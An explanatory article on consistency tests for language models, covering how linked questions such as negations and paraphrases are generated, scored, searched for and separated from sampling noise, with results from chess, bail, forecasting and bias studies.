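# Consistency tests for language models: how linked questions are generated, scored and separated from random variation

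## What a consistency test measures

A consistency test is a way of finding errors in a language model's answers without knowing the right ones. The tester asks the model several questions whose correct answers depend on one another, and checks whether the model's answers could all be right together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. The two probabilities add up to more than 100%, so the tester can tell before the election that at least one of them is wrong.

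### Answers that nobody can mark

Testers usually compare a model's answers with an answer key, but a forecast about 2028 has no key yet. They can use old questions with known outcomes instead, if they make sure those outcomes were not in the model's training data. Some topics also have too few old questions to be useful. Before 2020, for example, a tester would have found few resolved questions about pandemics.

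*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) explains why court decisions are hard to mark as right or wrong. If a court jails a suspect because a model predicted that they would commit a new crime, nobody will ever learn whether the prediction was right. Lawyers also disagree about what the right decision was, which is part of why appeal courts exist.

Some models are better than the people who would examine them. In chess, anyone can see who won the game, but no human can say whether a top engine judged a particular position correctly. Physics is getting close to this point. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49. The team had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts who had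 set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all the disputed answers proved to be right.

An answer key can contain its writers' mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists traced 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks to their causes. The model was at fault in 19 cases. In 194, the question or the reference solution was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions where the grader had failed every attempt by a strong model. Wrong keys would be overrepresented among those questions, so the proportions do not apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

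### The general form

Linked questions get round the missing key because a person can often see how two answers must fit together without knowing either of them. Fluri and colleagues put this in a general form. Let f be the model, x1, x2, … the questions, and f(x1), f(x2), … the model's answers. A consistency relation joins a condition P on the questions to a condition Q on the answers:

P(x1, x2, …) ⇒ Q(f(x1), f(x2), …)

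P has to be something a person can verify by reading the questions. Whenever P holds, Q must hold for the true answers, whatever those happen to be. For negation, P is "x2 is the denial of x1" and Q is "the two probabilities sum to one". A set of questions that satisfies P is a tuple, and a tuple on which the model's answers break Q is a violation. Some common relations:

- Negation: a claim and its denial have probabilities that sum to one, f(A) + f(not A) = 1.
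- Paraphrase: two wordings of the same question get the same answer, f(A) = f(A′).
- Implication: if A cannot happen without B, then A is no likelier than B, f(A) ≤ f(B).
- Conjunction: f(A and B) is at most the smaller of f(A) and f(B), and at least f(A) + f(B) − 1.
- Transitivity: a judge that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.

Fluri and colleagues illustrated implication with the 2026 football World Cup. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The lower limit on the probability that two events both happen is less obvious. If A has a probability of 80% and B 70%, then A has a 20% chance of not happening and B 30%. The chance that at least one doesn't happen is therefore no more than 50%, so the chance that both happen is at least 50%.

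Two forecasts that break the rules of probability cannot both come from one coherent view of the world, however uninformed that view is. A consistency test can therefore find an error in a pair of forecasts even when the outcome doesn't discredit either one. For example, a team's loss doesn't discredit a forecast that gave it a 50% chance of winning. Tests of transitivity also assume that the options have a true order.

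Fluri and colleagues mostly used relations that hold without exception. Looser rules might have caught more errors, but every violation of these relations on a properly linked tuple is a real error.

### Where the idea comes from

The method is older than language models. In software testing, a "test oracle" is whatever lets testers decide whether a program's output is correct. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker had pointed out that testers often don't have one in practice. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test programs without one.

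One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. If the network is large, nobody can tell by looking whether a path is the shortest, but the tester can run the program again from the destination to the start. If every link runs both ways, the two distances must be equal, and a difference means the program has a bug. Chen and colleagues planted a bug in the line that updated the running distances. The program returned 34 for the trip from c to a, which looked plausible, but the return trip exposed the error. This check is invalid for networks with one-way links, where the tester can instead check that the distance to a stop along the path plus the distance from there to the end equals the total.

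Chen and colleagues named the method metamorphic testing because new test cases evolve out of old ones. They were most interested in the tests that a program had passed. Testers usually did nothing more with these, but Chen and colleagues argued that they could use each one to generate further tests for the bugs it had missed.

Consistency tests are attractive for language models largely because they take less work than writing an answer key, which needs a label for every question. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that a tester can define a relation once and then apply it to millions of generated inputs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, reviewed 93 studies that combine the two fields and found that publications grew especially fast after 2024.

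Consistency rules are less certain for language than for networks. It is a mathematical fact that a path has the same length in both directions, but whether two English sentences are equivalent is a judgment. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. That rule is right for three labels, but it would be false if the program gave one to five stars.

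### Six steps, and one pair of questions

Suites of consistency tests cover very different subjects but follow much the same steps. Paleka and colleagues automated these steps for forecasts. The example here uses a question from their paper, "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", with invented model answers.

1. Choose a relation. Here it is negation, so the two probabilities must sum to one.
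2. Generate the tuples. A language model takes the question and writes its denial, "Will SpaceX fail to land people on Mars before 2030?", along with a paragraph that fixes what counts as a yes.
3. Verify them. The original question counts as a yes only if someone lands alive and then goes out onto the surface. The denial must therefore count as a yes if a crew lands and never leaves the ship.
4. Query the model, with each question in a separate conversation. Suppose it answers 0.08 to the original and 0.80 to the denial.
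5. Score the tuple. The answers sum to 0.88 and so miss by 0.12. If the tester has set a threshold of 0.1, this is a violation.
6. Aggregate. Suppose the tester runs 200 such pairs and 50 of them miss by more than 0.1. The violation rate is 25%, and the tester can also report the average miss.

Verification matters because a question and its supposed denial can both be true. The title of the Mars question reads "before 2030", but its detailed criteria run to December 31, 2030. If the denial took its deadline from the title while the original kept the one in the criteria, a landing in June 2030 would make both true. A sensible model could then give them probabilities that sum to more than one, and any violation reported on that pair would be a false alarm. Paleka and colleagues use a further call to a language model to reject pairs that are not true negations.

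It also matters that the questions are asked in separate conversations, because a model that sees both a question and its negation can answer one and subtract that probability from 1. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer the two together. The share of negation pairs whose probabilities summed to more than 0.2 away from 1 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. GPT-4's answers to paraphrased questions became, if anything, less consistent.

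Imel and Jin (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, accept that two conversations are two different situations and that probability theory does not force the answers to agree across them. They defend the requirement on practical grounds, because anyone who reads the number as the model's position on a claim needs it not to depend on whether the question states the claim or its complement. In their simulation of agents that exchange opinions, the small model Qwen3-4B gave claims and their complements probabilities that summed to 1.18 on average, rather than 1. On a separate set of 24 artificial worlds with exactly two possible outcomes each, the sum's distance from 1 was two to ten times as large as the change caused by paraphrasing, for all three of the small models they tried.

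### How often and how badly

The violation rate is the share of tuples whose answers are inconsistent by more than the threshold. Severity is how inconsistent a given tuple is. The two measures can rank a pair of systems in opposite orders. They did so in *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), which compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model asked to write out its probabilities. The test used 480 pairs of questions, one asking whether a label applied to a passage and the other whether it did not.

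| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 11.9% |
| Average miss | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 | 32 | 57 |

Qwen fails less often, but its failures are much worse. The last row is probably the most worrying in practice, because software that acts on whatever is "more likely than not" would accept both a statement and its denial, or reject both. A violation rate is hard to interpret on its own, and nearly meaningless without its threshold.

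A pair that sums to 1.2 and another that sums to 0.8 average out to a perfect 1.0, so Imel and Jin take the size of each miss before averaging. The signed average is still useful because it shows the direction of the error. Jev's pairs summed to 1.054 on average, so Jev leans slightly towards yes. Comparing a miss on a negation with a miss on a conjunction also requires a common unit.

### What follows from a violation, and from a pass

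The two answers about Mars imply different chances of a landing, 8% from the original question and 20% from the denial. At least one must be wrong, but the test does not show which. Both could be wrong, for example if the best estimate is 2%.

Averaging the two estimates gives 14%, and a model that always does this passes the negation test by construction. Imel and Jin tried averaging on their three models, in a simulation where each answer feeds into later questions. It reduced the mean error across the two wordings, but by the final round it had a lower error than the better of the two original wordings for only one model.

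Passing a consistency test establishes much less than failing one. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase tests. It also passes the other probability rules in the list above, four in all, even though its answers carry no information about the events. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, is 0.25 whatever happens. Catching this forecaster requires a more demanding rule, such as the rule that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. If the first two answers are 50%, the third must be 25%, but this forecaster answers 50%.

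Real models are rarely that crude, but they can be consistently wrong. A model that rates "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as certainly true and its denial as certainly false gets a perfect score on that pair. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) make the same point in their review of the field, *Consistency in Language Models*. Chen and colleagues had already encountered this asymmetry in 1998, in Manuel Blum's work on programs that check the output of other programs: an output the checker rejects is certainly wrong, but one it accepts may still be wrong. A single counterexample shows that a model is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent would require covering every possible input.

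### Answers that change from run to run

A model's answer usually varies from run to run, although the discussion so far has treated it as a fixed number. A language model writes one word (or fragment of a word) at a time, picking each from a range of candidates, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At zero the model always picks the most likely candidate, and higher settings give less likely ones more of a chance. The same prompt can therefore produce 0.08 on one run and 0.12 on the next. This variation, called sampling noise, can break a relation on its own. According to Zheng and colleagues, setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove it, because of details in the software and hardware. Novikova and colleagues warn that high temperatures may exaggerate inconsistency, because they push the model towards words it would not normally pick.

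Running unchanged prompts again shows how much the answers vary by chance. Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times and concluded that randomness explained less than 20% of the large violations they had found with paraphrases. Li and colleagues estimated that Jev's average inconsistency was about five times what its noise alone would produce.

Paleka and colleagues are fairly tolerant of small inconsistencies caused by noise, and would not discard an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on another. Fluri and colleagues are stricter about large amounts of noise. They argue that if randomness alone often makes a model contradict itself, nobody should trust it with a high-stakes decision.

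## Chess engines, forecasts and court decisions: sampling for violations and searching for them

Fluri and colleagues built the first suite of consistency tests for tasks where nobody knows the right answers: forecasting events, deciding legal cases and judging chess positions. They tested the March 2023 versions of two chat models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Those versions have long been superseded, so their scores are no guide to current models, but the test design is still useful. For forecasts and bail decisions, they sampled linked questions and counted the violations. For chess and human-rights cases, they also searched for inputs that would produce serious contradictions. Sampling and searching can produce very different numbers for the same model and relation.

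### Four checks on forecasts

The forecasting tests start from 380 questions, which grow to 1,220 with all their variants. They cover four relations, and each relation has its own formula for how badly a tuple breaks it:

- Negation (175 tuples of two questions): |f(A) + f(not A) − 1|.
- Paraphrase (104 tuples of four wordings): the highest of the four probabilities minus the lowest.
- Monotonicity (50 tuples of five dates): (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ compares the order of the forecasts with the order they ought to have.
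- Bayes' rule (51 tuples of four questions): the square root of |f(A given B) × f(B) − f(B given A) × f(A)|.

The monotonicity test applies to quantities that can only move one way. The number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall between 2025 and 2040, and the men's 100-metre record can't get slower. The model gives a figure for each of five years. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 1 if the figures are in the right order and −1 if they are in exactly the reverse order.

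For Bayes' rule, A might be a Republican victory in the 2024 presidential election and B a Republican win in the popular vote. P(A) × P(B | A) and P(B) × P(A | B) must be equal because both are the probability that A and B happen.

Fluri and colleagues ran each question three times at temperature zero and kept the median answer. They called a violation strong if its score was above 0.2.

| Strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
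|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Each row compares the two models fairly, but comparing one row with another is risky because a score of 0.2 means something different in each formula. The square root in the Bayes formula makes it very strict, so a tuple scores above 0.2 when the two products differ by more than 0.04. Suppose a model gives A and B 50% each, then gives B a 60% chance if A happens and A a 50% chance if B happens. The products are 0.30 and 0.25, so the tuple scores 0.22 and counts as a strong violation. A negation pair that was off by the same ten percentage points would score only 0.1.

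The monotonicity formula is lenient in a different way, since it depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the forecasts for two neighbouring years are in the wrong order, the score is 0.05, whether the predicted sprint record gets slower by a hundredth of a second or a full second.

Fluri and colleagues concluded from the Bayes results that complicated rules may keep exposing errors even as models improve greatly. The average score on that rule barely changed, from 0.28 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.25 for GPT-4. But the formula probably explains much of why the Bayes rates are so high. Other researchers later developed severity measures that put different rules on one scale.

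Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation scores came from mistakes in reading or reporting rather than from inconsistent beliefs about the world. The model overlooked the word "not", or it reasoned correctly and then reported the probability of the opposite event. A model that puts an event at 90% and makes such a mistake on the negated question gives 90% to both the event and its negation, for a score of 0.8. GPT-4 handled negation correctly. Both models also tended to answer in multiples of 5%, but this rounding can create a violation of at most 0.05 on some of the checks, which is far too little to explain the strong violations.

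GPT-4 was tested partly on questions it had written itself, including all the paraphrases. Fluri and colleagues argue that this can only improve its results, because a model should find text like its own easier to handle. Its failures are therefore still valid evidence of inconsistency, but some of its passes may be due to this advantage.

### Bail decisions that improved when the record got worse

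For the bail test, Fluri and colleagues used records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate a commercial risk-scoring tool. Each record gives the suspect's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The researchers gave each record to GPT-3.5-turbo and asked it whether to release the suspect on bail.

A worse criminal record should never get a more lenient answer, even though nobody can say which of these decisions were right. For each of 1,560 suspects, Fluri and colleagues created ten altered records, five worse and five better. They changed a misdemeanour to a felony or the reverse, or added or removed earlier offences, and did not change the demographic details.

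Earlier researchers had given people and models similar records and asked whether the suspect would reoffend within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead. Beyond some number of crimes, one more could conceivably make a person less likely to reoffend, though this is unlikely. But nobody should get bail because they committed an extra crime, so it is safer to assume a fixed relation between the number of crimes and the answer for bail than for reoffending.

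For 78 of the 1,560 suspects (5%), the model was more lenient towards the worse record. Most of these violations were partial shifts, such as from "no" to "undecided" on a worse record. Only ten were outright reversals. In three of these, the model refused bail on the real record and granted it on a worse one, and in the other seven it granted bail on the real record and refused it on a better one. At a temperature of 0.5, there were 21 violations and two outright reversals.

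The 5% is a rate per suspect, and each suspect had ten chances to produce a violation, so even this simple count partly reflects the worst of ten comparisons. If each of the 78 suspects with a violation produced only one, the rate per comparison would be 0.5%.

Fluri and colleagues think the violation rate is low because the records contain so few features that a model can handle them with a simple rule. The rule needn't be a good one, since a judge that refused bail to everybody would pass this test perfectly.

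### Breeding bad chess positions

Strong chess engines rarely fail, so random sampling finds few violations. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human, scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Only pawns and castling depend on which way the board faces. In a position with no pawns or castling rights, rotating or mirroring the whole board doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same.

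Fluri and colleagues tested 200,000 random boards of this kind and found a gap of more than 0.5 on only 0.09% of them. In these rare failures, rotating or reflecting the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%.

Stronger settings make failures rarer still. Leela looks ahead by exploring possible continuations, and the user sets how many. Another test checks whether the score holds steady after the move Leela recommends. When Fluri and colleagues increased the number of continuations eightfold in this test, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. At the strongest setting, they found no gap above 0.75 in any of the master-level positions they tried.

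They therefore tried a genetic algorithm, which breeds bad positions from less bad ones:

1. Generate 1,000 random boards. Both sides have the same four pieces, with no pawns.
2. Score every board by the gap between Leela's evaluation of it and of the same board turned by 180 degrees.
3. Select boards with large gaps as parents.
4. Pair the parents and exchange some of their pieces, for example the knights on one board for the bishops on the other.
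5. Change each board slightly at random. The algorithm might move one piece, replace a type of piece for both players, or give the move to the other player.
6. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with 1,000 new boards, until 50,000 boards have been tested.

Every board this procedure can produce still has no pawns or castling rights, so the relation holds automatically. The algorithm uses only the engine's scores and needs no access to its internals.

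Fluri and colleagues ran the search three times and compared the results with those from 50,000 random boards. They used a stronger setting for Leela than in the test of 200,000 boards.

| Gap larger than | Random boards | Search, run 1 | Search, run 2 | Search, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
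| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The search found fewer small failures than random sampling, about the same number above 0.1, and several times as many large ones. This makes sense because the algorithm rewards only large gaps, so it concentrates on boards near the worst ones it has found and misses many where Leela is slightly off. It may also have found fewer small failures because it tested only half-turns, while the main random experiment took the largest gap over seven rotations and reflections of each board.

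Fluri and colleagues report that searching finds up to nine times as many failures as sampling. That figure comes from the row for gaps above 0.75, where searching found about 45 boards and sampling about 5, a count that could easily have been 3 or 8. The 45 boards probably represent fewer than 45 separate bugs. Boards in the same population descend from common parents, and the random changes include rotating and flipping the whole board, so one weakness in Leela can appear many times. The evidence that searching finds worse failures is good, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

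### The fact that mattered most

In the human-rights test, Fluri and colleagues used information from inside the model. The cases come from the European Court of Human Rights, and each is a list of facts in ordinary prose. A small language model trained on legal text predicted whether human rights had been violated and was right about 82% of the time. Rewording a fact shouldn't change the prediction.

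Fluri and colleagues first reworded facts at random. For each of 500 cases, they picked ten facts and tried three paraphrases of each, changing one fact at a time. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that they kept the original meaning. The predictions hardly changed, and the few that flipped had been close to 50%.

This model gives each fact a weight before combining the facts into a prediction, and anyone with access to the model can read the weights. Fluri and colleagues then paraphrased the fact with the largest weight. The prediction flipped in 50% of the cases where the model had originally predicted no violation, but in only 7% of the cases where it had predicted one. They interpreted the difference as a strong bias towards predicting violations.

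Both experiments used the same model and tested the same relation. A tester who had only reworded random facts would have called the model very consistent. The second experiment required only one inspection of the model's weights instead of 20 generations of breeding, but outsiders can't see the weights of most commercial models.

Part of the effect may come from unfamiliar vocabulary. In the sample paraphrases that Fluri and colleagues showed to GPT-3.5-turbo, "the first applicant" becomes "the primary petitioner". A human reader would take both to mean the same person, but the Court's judgments normally say "applicant", so a model trained on them may have had few examples of "petitioner". The flipped prediction is still an error, but perhaps one that few real cases would trigger.

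### Letting a language model do the searching

Chess positions are easy to breed, because almost any rearrangement of the pieces gives another usable test. Sentences are harder. If you cut two forecasting questions in half and swap the halves, you mostly get nonsense. Researchers who search for inconsistent answers in text therefore often have a language model write the new questions. Zheng and colleagues call this closed-loop testing when the model also runs the tests and learns from the results. The loop usually looks like this:

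1. Propose new linked questions.
2. Verify that the link really holds.
3. Query the target model, preferably several times.
4. Score how far the answers break the relation.
5. Refine the proposals, using the worst cases so far as examples.

Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, ran such a loop on forecasts. They tested whether the probability of A times the probability of B given A equalled the probability of both. They started with 100 tuples from the suite by Paleka and colleagues and selected the ten on which the target model was least consistent. A second language model used these ten to suggest topics likely to cause similar inconsistencies and wrote new questions on those topics. The target gave five forecasts for each question, and the results went back to the second model. The loop stopped once it had found 30 tuples with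 a severity above 0.30. The second model then produced 30 more in the same style.

As the search went on, questions about sports and politics became rarer, while technology and AI kept a large share. Results like this help developers see where a model's problems are. For example, Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet exaggerated the connection between quantum computing and artificial general intelligence.

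The same target model looked almost twice as inconsistent when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions as when the weaker Llama-3.1-70B did. Average severity was 0.62 versus 0.33 against GPT-4o, and 0.71 versus 0.37 against Llama-3.1-70B itself. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger models are better at finding inconsistencies, which is plausible. But more intricate questions also leave more room for errors in how they are linked, which would raise the score too.

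The writer can also start from the target's earlier output. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a program that takes the target's answer to a multiple-choice question and its explanation, and breaks the text into short statements such as "Sikh person, was, giving information". The program uses these to write yes-or-no questions and the answers that would agree with the explanation. If the target answers differently, it has contradicted itself. No answer key is necessary, because the expected answers come from the target's own explanation.

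Another approach is to train a model specifically to find violations. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to paraphrase factual questions that another model had answered correctly. The small model was rewarded only if its paraphrase kept the meaning and the other model now got the answer wrong. It received a bonus for paraphrases unlike the others in the same batch, since otherwise it could earn rewards by producing near-copies. This method does use an answer key, which shows which of the two answers is wrong. However, it ignores questions the other model got wrong in their original form, where the answers might be just as unstable.

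In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) searched for questions that a model answers differently depending on an irrelevant trait of the user. In one such question, the user requests an email proposing how three company founders should divide the shares. Grok-4 proposed 40% for the sender if he was male and an equal third if she was female.

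The search divides the questions into topics, each with a quota. For the next round, it raises the quotas of topics that produced many good finds and lowers the quotas of topics that keep recurring. It also reserves part of every round for untried topics, so that it doesn't only find variations on one discovery.

A search can also choose among rewriting rules rather than individual questions. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) started from 240 rules, such as deleting characters or substituting synonyms, which a tester can combine. They wanted small groups of rules that caused many failures with little testing effort. They compared four genetic algorithms with random search on two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, using two tasks for each. All four algorithms beat random search in every comparison.

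### Keeping the search honest about meaning

Text differs most from chess in step 2 of the loop. A search that rewards disagreement between answers will also reward a "paraphrase" that changes the question's meaning, because a different question is likely to get a different answer.

Hyun and colleagues lower the score of such rewrites by multiplying the failure rate by a similarity score. In their example, repeated deletions can turn the review "Nothing - All good for purpose" into "Nohin! - All od fr purpe". If this rewrite causes failures 68% of the time but has a similarity of only 0.11, it scores 0.07, while a gentler rewrite with a failure rate of 33% and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. This method works well for garbled text but less well for small edits that reverse the meaning, since a sentence that has lost the word "not" still looks much like the original.

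Yu and colleagues are stricter. They use a judge model to compare each paraphrase with the original, and the paraphrase scores zero if the judge classifies its meaning as changed.

Much of their headline improvement comes from more paraphrases passing this check. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 55% of the trained writer's paraphrases, against 34% for the same writer before training. But the judge accepted 87% of the trained writer's paraphrases and only 65% of the untrained one's, and a rejected paraphrase can't count as a failure. Dividing by these shares gives a failure rate per valid paraphrase of about 53% before training and about 63% after. Training therefore made the paraphrases harder, but it had a larger effect on how many were valid.

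In the search by Staab and colleagues, a difference between two answers isn't always a fault. Good medical advice may well depend on the patient's sex. A judge model therefore gives each question a score from 1 to 5 for the bias in the answers, for how relevant the trait is, and for how openly the model discusses the issue. It also notes whether the difference arises because the model refused to answer one version, which scores 1, or not, which scores 0. The search then maximises

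fitness = bias × (1 − relevance/5) × (1 − acknowledgment/5) × (1 − refusal/2)

The highest possible score is 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2, and a question needs at least 1.8 to rank as a strong find. A refusal halves the score, to 1.6 at most, so a difference that comes entirely from a refusal cannot qualify. This exclusion is debatable, because refusing one group can itself be a form of bias, as Staab and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the formula because they wanted to concentrate on answers. Human annotators checked the questions for the final collection.

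### Why a searched rate isn't a frequency

The violation rate in a random sample estimates how often the model would contradict itself on more questions of the same kind. A search picks questions because the model did badly on them, so the share of violations among those questions mostly reflects how well the search worked.

The forecasting loop by Brown and colleagues stops after 30 violations and then adds 30 similar questions, so at least half of its final set consists of violations whichever model is tested. An excellent forecaster and a terrible one would therefore get similar results, although the loop would take longer to find 30 violations from the excellent one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that scores from adaptive tests are hard to interpret.

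The rate also depends on how many attempts the tester makes. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5 one paraphrase of each factual question it had answered correctly, it failed on 9.9% of them. When they gave it five paraphrases from the same writer and counted a question as failed if any of them caused a wrong answer, the rate was 26.0%. With 50 paraphrases it would presumably be higher still.

If every paraphrase had an independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, GPT-5 would make at least one error across five paraphrases on about 41% of the questions. The actual figure is much lower, so the errors must be concentrated on certain questions.

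Even a random sample describes only the population it came from. Leela's 0.09% applies to random boards with eight pieces and no pawns, which rarely occur in master-level games. On positions from such games, a different test, which swaps the two players' pieces, produced gaps above 0.5 less than 0.01% of the time.

Searches can still support comparisons between models if a separate search is run against each model with the same budget. Reusing the questions found by a search against one model is less fair, because they were selected for only that model's failures. Staab and colleagues reduced this problem by building their shared question set from searches against several models.

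Testers can also improve their odds of finding a violation while still estimating the violation rate. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM*, divide the possible test inputs into groups and sample from each group in proportion to its size. They proved that this is never worse than random selection at detecting faults, however the tester divides the inputs.

For example, suppose a model never fails on one of two equally large topics and fails on 20% of questions about the other. Two questions drawn at random have a 19% chance of including at least one failure, while one question from each topic has a 20% chance. The gain is tiny, but it requires no extra questions, and the sample still gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on ordinary programs rather than language models, but the same mathematics applies to both.

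### Search is drawn to lucky noise

A search compares many scores and keeps the highest. If the scores contain random variation, the search will tend to keep cases where that variation raised the score.

Random variation alone can produce strong violations in a perfectly consistent model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 pairs of paraphrases, and the two answers in each pair have the same long-run average. Each answer varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the gap between two answers has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. A typical gap is around 0.06. But if the noise is normally distributed, about five of the 1,000 gaps will be above 0.2, the threshold Fluri and colleagues used for a strong violation, and the largest will be about 0.24.

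A bigger search makes this worse because it produces a larger false result. The largest gap would be about 0.19 with 100 pairs and about 0.28 with 10,000.

Asking the winning pair again shows that its large gap came from noise. The new gap is another draw from the same noise, so it will be about 0.06 on average and has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding 0.2 again.

The same effect applies to real inconsistencies, but they shrink rather than disappear. Suppose the true gaps vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.07, the same as the noise. Then a pair that showed a gap of 0.24 during the search has an expected true gap of 0.12, so on average half of the observed gap is noise.

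Staab and colleagues ran into this problem while developing their method. Some questions looked biased only because the answers happened to vary in the right direction. In a loop, these mistakes also affect later rounds, because new questions are modelled on the ones that looked biased. The team now collects three answers for each version of a question before judging it, and Brown and colleagues collect five forecasts. In the imaginary example, averaging five answers on each side would reduce the largest gap from 0.24 to about 0.11.

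Random variation is much less of a concern for the chess results. Fluri and colleagues ran Leela in an almost completely deterministic mode, so a gap of 0.75 on one run will recur on the next.

### Retesting the finds

Averaging makes lucky finds smaller but doesn't remove the bias, because the tester still reports the same answers that led to the selection. To remove it, the tester finalizes the list of finds and the threshold when the search ends, asks all the questions again in fresh conversations, and calculates the severity from the new answers alone.

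Suppose a search returns 20 pairs with gaps above 0.2, and the questions are then run again. If all the gaps were noise of the kind in the example, the expected number of pairs above 0.2 on the rerun would be about 0.09. If 15 pairs exceed 0.2 again, most of the inconsistencies are real, and the new gaps are fair estimates of their size. Estimating how common such pairs are still requires a separate random sample. Several new runs per question take little compute at this stage, because only 20 pairs are left.

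Rerunning the model can't reveal that two questions were wrongly linked. If they ask different things, a good model will answer them differently every time, so the apparent violation will survive the retest. Searches pick up these pairs as readily as they pick up noise. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 generated pairs are not true paraphrases and that sensible answers to them differ by more than 0.3, while only 10 of the true paraphrases produce a gap that large. A check of random pairs would find that 98% are true paraphrases, but two thirds of the pairs a search finds with gaps above 0.3 would be false alarms.

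Somebody therefore has to check the apparent violations. Fluri and colleagues expect this to matter more as models improve, because real errors will become rarer, testers will have to accept looser links between questions to find any, and people or trustworthy models will have to vet the results.

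## Generating linked forecasting questions automatically

Rerunning a test doesn't fix questions that were linked wrongly, so an automated suite is only as reliable as the program that writes its tuples of linked questions. Paleka and colleagues built such a program for yes-or-no forecasts. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o for nearly all the writing and checking, and produced 5,000 tuples for their main experiments, 500 for each of ten relations, and another 3,000 about events up to 2028.

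### Where the base questions come from

The program starts from unlinked questions, called base questions. Each has a title, a body that states what counts as a yes, and a resolution date, by which the answer should be known. The forecaster receives only the title and body, so a deadline that appears in neither does not affect the forecast.

Some base questions come from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Paleka and colleagues collected over 500 that resolved between May 1 and August 15, 2024, and had originally been due to resolve in that period. They kept the 242 that passed a quality filter. Without the condition on the original due date, the set would contain too many questions with the answer yes, because a question like "Will the minister resign by 2026?" can only resolve early if the minister resigns.

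A second set comes from news articles from July and August 2024. GPT-4o judged 744 of 1,019 articles concrete enough to use and drafted 832 questions from them, of which 221 passed validation. Some articles contradicted later ones, as when President Biden confirmed that he was running for re-election and then withdrew. The researchers therefore dropped older articles that named mostly the same people, places and organisations as a newer one. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet phrased questions better than GPT-4o but sometimes added facts that weren't in the article, which was one reason for the validation step.

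Most questions drawn from the news have the answer yes, because news articles mainly report things that happened. To balance this, GPT-4o wrote variants with some details changed. A question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest became one about Pakistan's wheat and sugarcane, and another about Turkey's wheat and hazelnuts. This produced 4,763 questions. A model with web access then looked up the answers. The researchers discarded questions it couldn't settle and those where its answer disagreed with the article, which left 2,621. They used all of these to build tuples, and 1,000 of them to measure the models' accuracy. Wrong answers would distort the accuracy figures but not the consistency tests, which don't use the answers.

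The questions about 2028 come from topic prompts. GPT-4o receives six example questions, a category and a few tags, such as "Brazil" or "NBA", and writes new titles. The prompt also gives the date as October 1, 2024, because GPT-4o might otherwise ask about events that have already happened since its training data ended. Models that get similar prompts tend to repeat themselves, so the program removes near-duplicates by comparing the titles' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. GPT-4o then writes the bodies and dates. The final set has 900 base questions.

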